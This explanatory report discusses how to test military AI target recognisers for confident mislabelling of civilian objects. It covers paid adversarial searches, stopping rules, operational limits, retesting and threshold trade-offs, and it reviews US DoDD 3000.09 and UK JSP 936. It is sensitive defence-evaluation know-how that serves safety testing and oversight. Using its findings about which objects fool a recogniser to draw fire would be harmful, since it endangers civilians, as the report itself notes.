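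Editing the pipes out of a picture of a truck is easier than unloading the truck, but the classifier may react to traces of the editing. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, similarly advises care with synthetic data because AI "can cue on different features of the data than a human".

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

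Developers often ask people to check the cases that a classifier is unsure about, but this won't uncover a crane truck that scores 0.99 as a rocket launcher. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) describes a way to find such cases. People were paid to submit examples that a classifier would get wrong, and the reward grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

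People working this way found more errors than the usual checks did, and many more errors in which the classifier was confident. The errors tended to fall into coherent groups of cases that the classifier had missed completely, which suggests that finding one strange object can help testers find others.

For a target recogniser, the evaluators could pay £20 for each new type of civilian object that it labels hostile, plus a bonus that rises evenly from nothing at the threshold to £200 at a score of 1. With the threshold at 0.90, an object scoring 0.92 would earn £60 in total and one scoring 0.99 would earn £200.

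Searchers should be paid for each new type of object, because if every photograph earned money, someone could submit the same truck 40 times. The evaluators have to confirm that each object is civilian under the labelling rule they wrote before the test. They should also accept only objects that someone in the district might really own. Otherwise a searcher could build a plywood tank and collect the full bonus, and the army would learn very little about how the system handles ordinary objects such as farm machinery.

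The evaluators should limit who sees the resulting list of failures, because an opponent who obtained it could use the listed objects to draw fire.

### When to stop searching

Evaluators should decide in advance when the search for failures will stop. Otherwise, a developer can end it as soon as the results become embarrassing, and a determined sceptic can continue until something fails. The simplest stopping rule is a budget, such as 300 hours of work or 150 new object types.

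Another rule is to stop when the search no longer finds failures, for example after 30 new types in a row without a hostile label. This saves money, but the result is easy to misread. If one in twenty of the types that searchers bring in would fail, any particular 30 have a 21% chance (0.95^30) of all passing. A long enough search will eventually produce such a run, on average after about 73 types. The search would then stop even though searchers were still just as likely to find failures.

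Evaluators could combine the two by using at least the fixed budget, then continuing until 30 types in a row pass. They could also stop early if the system does very badly. Once the recogniser has labelled ten different types as hostile, sending it back to its developer probably matters more than finding an eleventh.

The report should state how many types of object the searchers tried, how long they spent and what they knew about the classifier. Finding no failures in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding none in 300 hours with access to every score.

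### Why found failures do not give a rate

One failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists, however many other civilian objects the system correctly rejects. To demonstrate one, the evaluators need to show the system labelling a civilian object hostile at the threshold the army will use. They must have confirmed the object's identity and photographed it with the right sensor, in conditions where the army plans to use the system.

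The failures can't be used to calculate a hostile-label rate, because the searchers chose objects they hoped the classifier would mislabel. Suppose they try 150 types of object and 30 get a hostile label. That 20% rate depends as much on the searchers as on the classifier. More skilful searchers might have reached 50% with the same classifier, and a report that included only the objects labelled hostile would give 100%.

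Evaluators can still include a failure found by searching in the overall rate if they know how often the drone encounters that type of object. If the type never appeared in the log, its frequency is unknown. The worst case remains 3.3%, because that figure was already calculated by assuming that the system would label every unlogged type hostile. The discovery makes that assumption more plausible.

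A search that finds nothing can't lower the upper limit from the random sample either. But it is a reason to trust the system somewhat more, especially if the searchers were good at finding failures in other classifiers. Evaluators could check the searchers' skill by giving them an older recogniser with known weaknesses.

Retraining the system on the objects found in the search turns them into in-library confusers. To check whether retraining fixed the underlying weakness, evaluators therefore need related objects that the developer hasn't seen. If the system was retrained on drainage pipes, they might test it on timber poles or scaffolding tubes.

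### Naming the conditions for which a result holds

The other response to untested objects is to keep the weapon away from them. JSP 936 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions for which developers design a system. It requires measures to bound the system's behaviour, with limits that "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional". A test report can supply these limits by listing what the test covered.

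| Condition | Covered by the farming test | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One district | The next valley, a town |
| Season and time | June to September; midday, an hour after sunset, before dawn | The October beet harvest, winter |
| Sensor and range | One infrared camera at 500 and 1,000 metres | Other cameras, 2,000 metres |
| Objects | An inventory of 300 types, 60 of them tested | Types missing from the inventory |
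| System | One software version, one threshold, the mission settings used | Any change to these |

The drone's software can enforce some of these limits by withholding a hostile label outside a boundary on the map, after a certain date or above a certain height. Other limits depend on people, because the software has no information about events such as a pipeline contractor bringing 40 unfamiliar machines into the district. Somebody on the commander's staff has to find out about such events and be able to suspend use.

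The limits should be based on what the drone will encounter, which may differ from what the mission plan assumes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to strike a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article discusses whether the commander's original decision still covers an attack on the scattered tanks. The change also affects how well the test results apply, because drones sent to an open field would now be searching among many more civilian objects, such as barns and parked harvesters.

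### What should trigger a new test

A test result stops applying when something it depended on changes, such as the region where the drone is used. Evaluators don't have to repeat every test for a new region. They can compare its inventory with the old one, test any new types, and recalculate the rate with the new region's mix. A harvest calls for the same steps, ideally a few weeks before the machines come out.

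A software update can change the recogniser's answers for every object. Retraining it to name one more kind of launcher may leave its other errors in place and add new ones, so evaluators should retest all the old objects as well as a fresh sample. Changes to the detector, the camera's image processing or the threshold also count as updates.

The army can use the number of objects that the system rejects to notice unexpected changes. Suppose the system rejected an average of 50 objects per flight over 100 flights, with a standard deviation of 12. The army could investigate whenever the system rejects more than 86 objects in a flight, which is three standard deviations above average. The cause might be new machines on the roads or a dirty lens.

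This alarm has a serious weakness, because the count of rejected objects doesn't rise when the system labels a new kind of harvester hostile. The army should therefore also track the number of hostile labels and have people identify a random sample of both the rejected objects and those labeled hostile.

How much change justifies a new test depends partly on cost, and US policy on systems that shoot down or disable drones now leans towards fewer repeats. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on these systems. If a system has already passed a safety review for a particular use, the military services can't require another one unless a "material change" has added a new risk. They must also reuse existing test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.

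A hostile-label rate depends on the civilian objects nearby as well as on the threat. Two bases might face the same attack drone, but only one might be beside an airfield used by crop-spraying aircraft. Avoiding duplicate tests is sensible, and delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base, but the rule works for this kind of error only if officials treat a different set of civilian objects as a material change.

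### The cost of a stricter threshold

An army worried about untested objects can also raise the threshold for identifying a target, but the system will then miss more real targets. In an invented example, a drone encounters 1,000 unfamiliar civilian objects and 20 real targets in a week.

| Threshold | Targets labelled hostile | Civilian objects labelled hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
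|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 | 50 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 25 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 10 | 56% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents 25 wrong labels but causes the system to miss three more targets, a ratio of about eight to one. The next step prevents 15 wrong labels and misses five more targets, a ratio of three to one. Even at 0.99, more than half of the hostile labels are wrong, because civilian objects outnumber targets by 50 to one.

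Missed targets can harm people too, since a rocket launcher that the drone ignores may go on firing. They also create pressure to lower the threshold again, which would invalidate the test result.

A stricter threshold does little about the civilian objects a search is best at finding, those that score very high as targets. A truck that scores 0.99 as a rocket launcher passes almost any threshold the army could tolerate. Forbidding use near pipeline work would prevent that error without changing the system's performance elsewhere.

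### What official policy requires in the United States

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Its purposes include setting guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures. Weapons with autonomous functions must go through realistic testing, and must be tested again after changes to confirm that safety features still work. They must also complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator.

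These rules support both retesting and limits on use. But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate for civilian objects or specifically require tests on objects absent from training. Detailed methods belong in the department's test manuals and guidebooks.

The directive's best-known standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. An evaluator can't use the phrase to set a pass mark for a classifier.

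A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The deadline passed in September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still current. The same report describes an unpublished April 2026 change to targeting doctrine, which envisages a move towards systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. If that happens, fewer operators will be able to correct a wrong label before an attack.

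### What JSP 936 requires in the United Kingdom

JSP 936 is much more specific about tests. The Ministry of Defence describes it as the principal policy framework for its use of AI. The published version dates from November 2024. In the directive, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended practice.

| Subject | Requirement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tests within the operating domain | Cover the whole domain, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | Must |
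| Inputs outside the domain | Demonstrate safe behaviour | Must |
| Independent data | Collect verification data separately from training data, where possible | Should |
| Sufficiency of the tests | Give evidence, such as how much of the domain they covered | Should |
| Updates to the AI | Test both old and new behaviour | Must |
| Use in the field | Monitor performance, and check that conditions remain within the domain | Must |

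The directive requires developers to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design", and to show safe behaviour on inputs outside the operating domain. These requirements come close to covering objects absent from training, which the directive doesn't mention.

Which of these rules applies to a crane truck depends on how the developer describes the domain. If the domain is "farmland in this district from June to September", the crane truck is inside it, and the rule on realistic edge cases applies. A developer could try to satisfy that rule by testing tanks seen from awkward angles. If the description instead lists the objects the system can name, the crane truck is outside the domain, and the developer has to show that the system handles it safely. An evaluator could remove the ambiguity by writing the civilian inventory into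 the domain description and requiring tests on types absent from training.

JSP 936 sets no error rate either. Each project must set performance targets and show that it meets them to a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". Where AI replaces people, the directive suggests that it may be appropriate to show that the AI performs at least as well as they do. For a target recogniser, evaluators could show trained operators the same test images. If the operators labelled 3% of the civilian images hostile and the software labelled 5% hostile, the software would fail on this measure, provided it found no more of the real targets than they did.

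The ministry forbids adopting an AI system when the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk. It also requires that any system found operating outside acceptable bounds be taken out of use until officials review it.

### Whether the requirements can be met

The ministry presents JSP 936 partly as an aspiration. A cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply are told to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The directive also states that nobody is likely to identify every possible input outside a system's intended design. That is realistic for an unlimited class such as civilian objects, but it means two teams could test very different numbers of unfamiliar objects and both claim to comply.

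Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, also identified practical problems in applying the directive's requirements. In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists uncertainty about testing and assurance among the reasons the Department of Defense has been slow to adopt AI. It proposes that developers state explicit claims about a system, attach the evidence for each, and maintain them after the system enters service. In this format, a claim about civilian objects could name the district, season and threshold, and expire when any of them changed.

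Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised US directive had turned a vague review process into a workable one, with a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee it, while adding no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Both views can be right, because officials can follow a clear procedure without telling outsiders which civilian objects they tested.

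British critics make a similar complaint about secrecy. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls on the government to invest in mandatory testing and be more open about how it uses military AI. JSP 936 already requires the ministry to run many tests, so this call is better read as a demand for tests that outsiders can see and enforce.

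MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which US officials Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems expand. Combat exposes a system to objects that no inventory contained. But it is a poor way to measure how often the system wrongly labels objects as hostile unless someone later identifies what the weapon hit, and people often can't reach the site. In competitions, the organisers choose the objects and may include no civilian ones.

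Monitoring in the field has the same weakness. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the UK ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If the ministry doesn't know when a strike has hit a tractor, it can't compare the hostile-label rate in use with the rate from the test. Human review of each label may not fill the gap, because an operator who approves a wrong label doesn't record it as wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.
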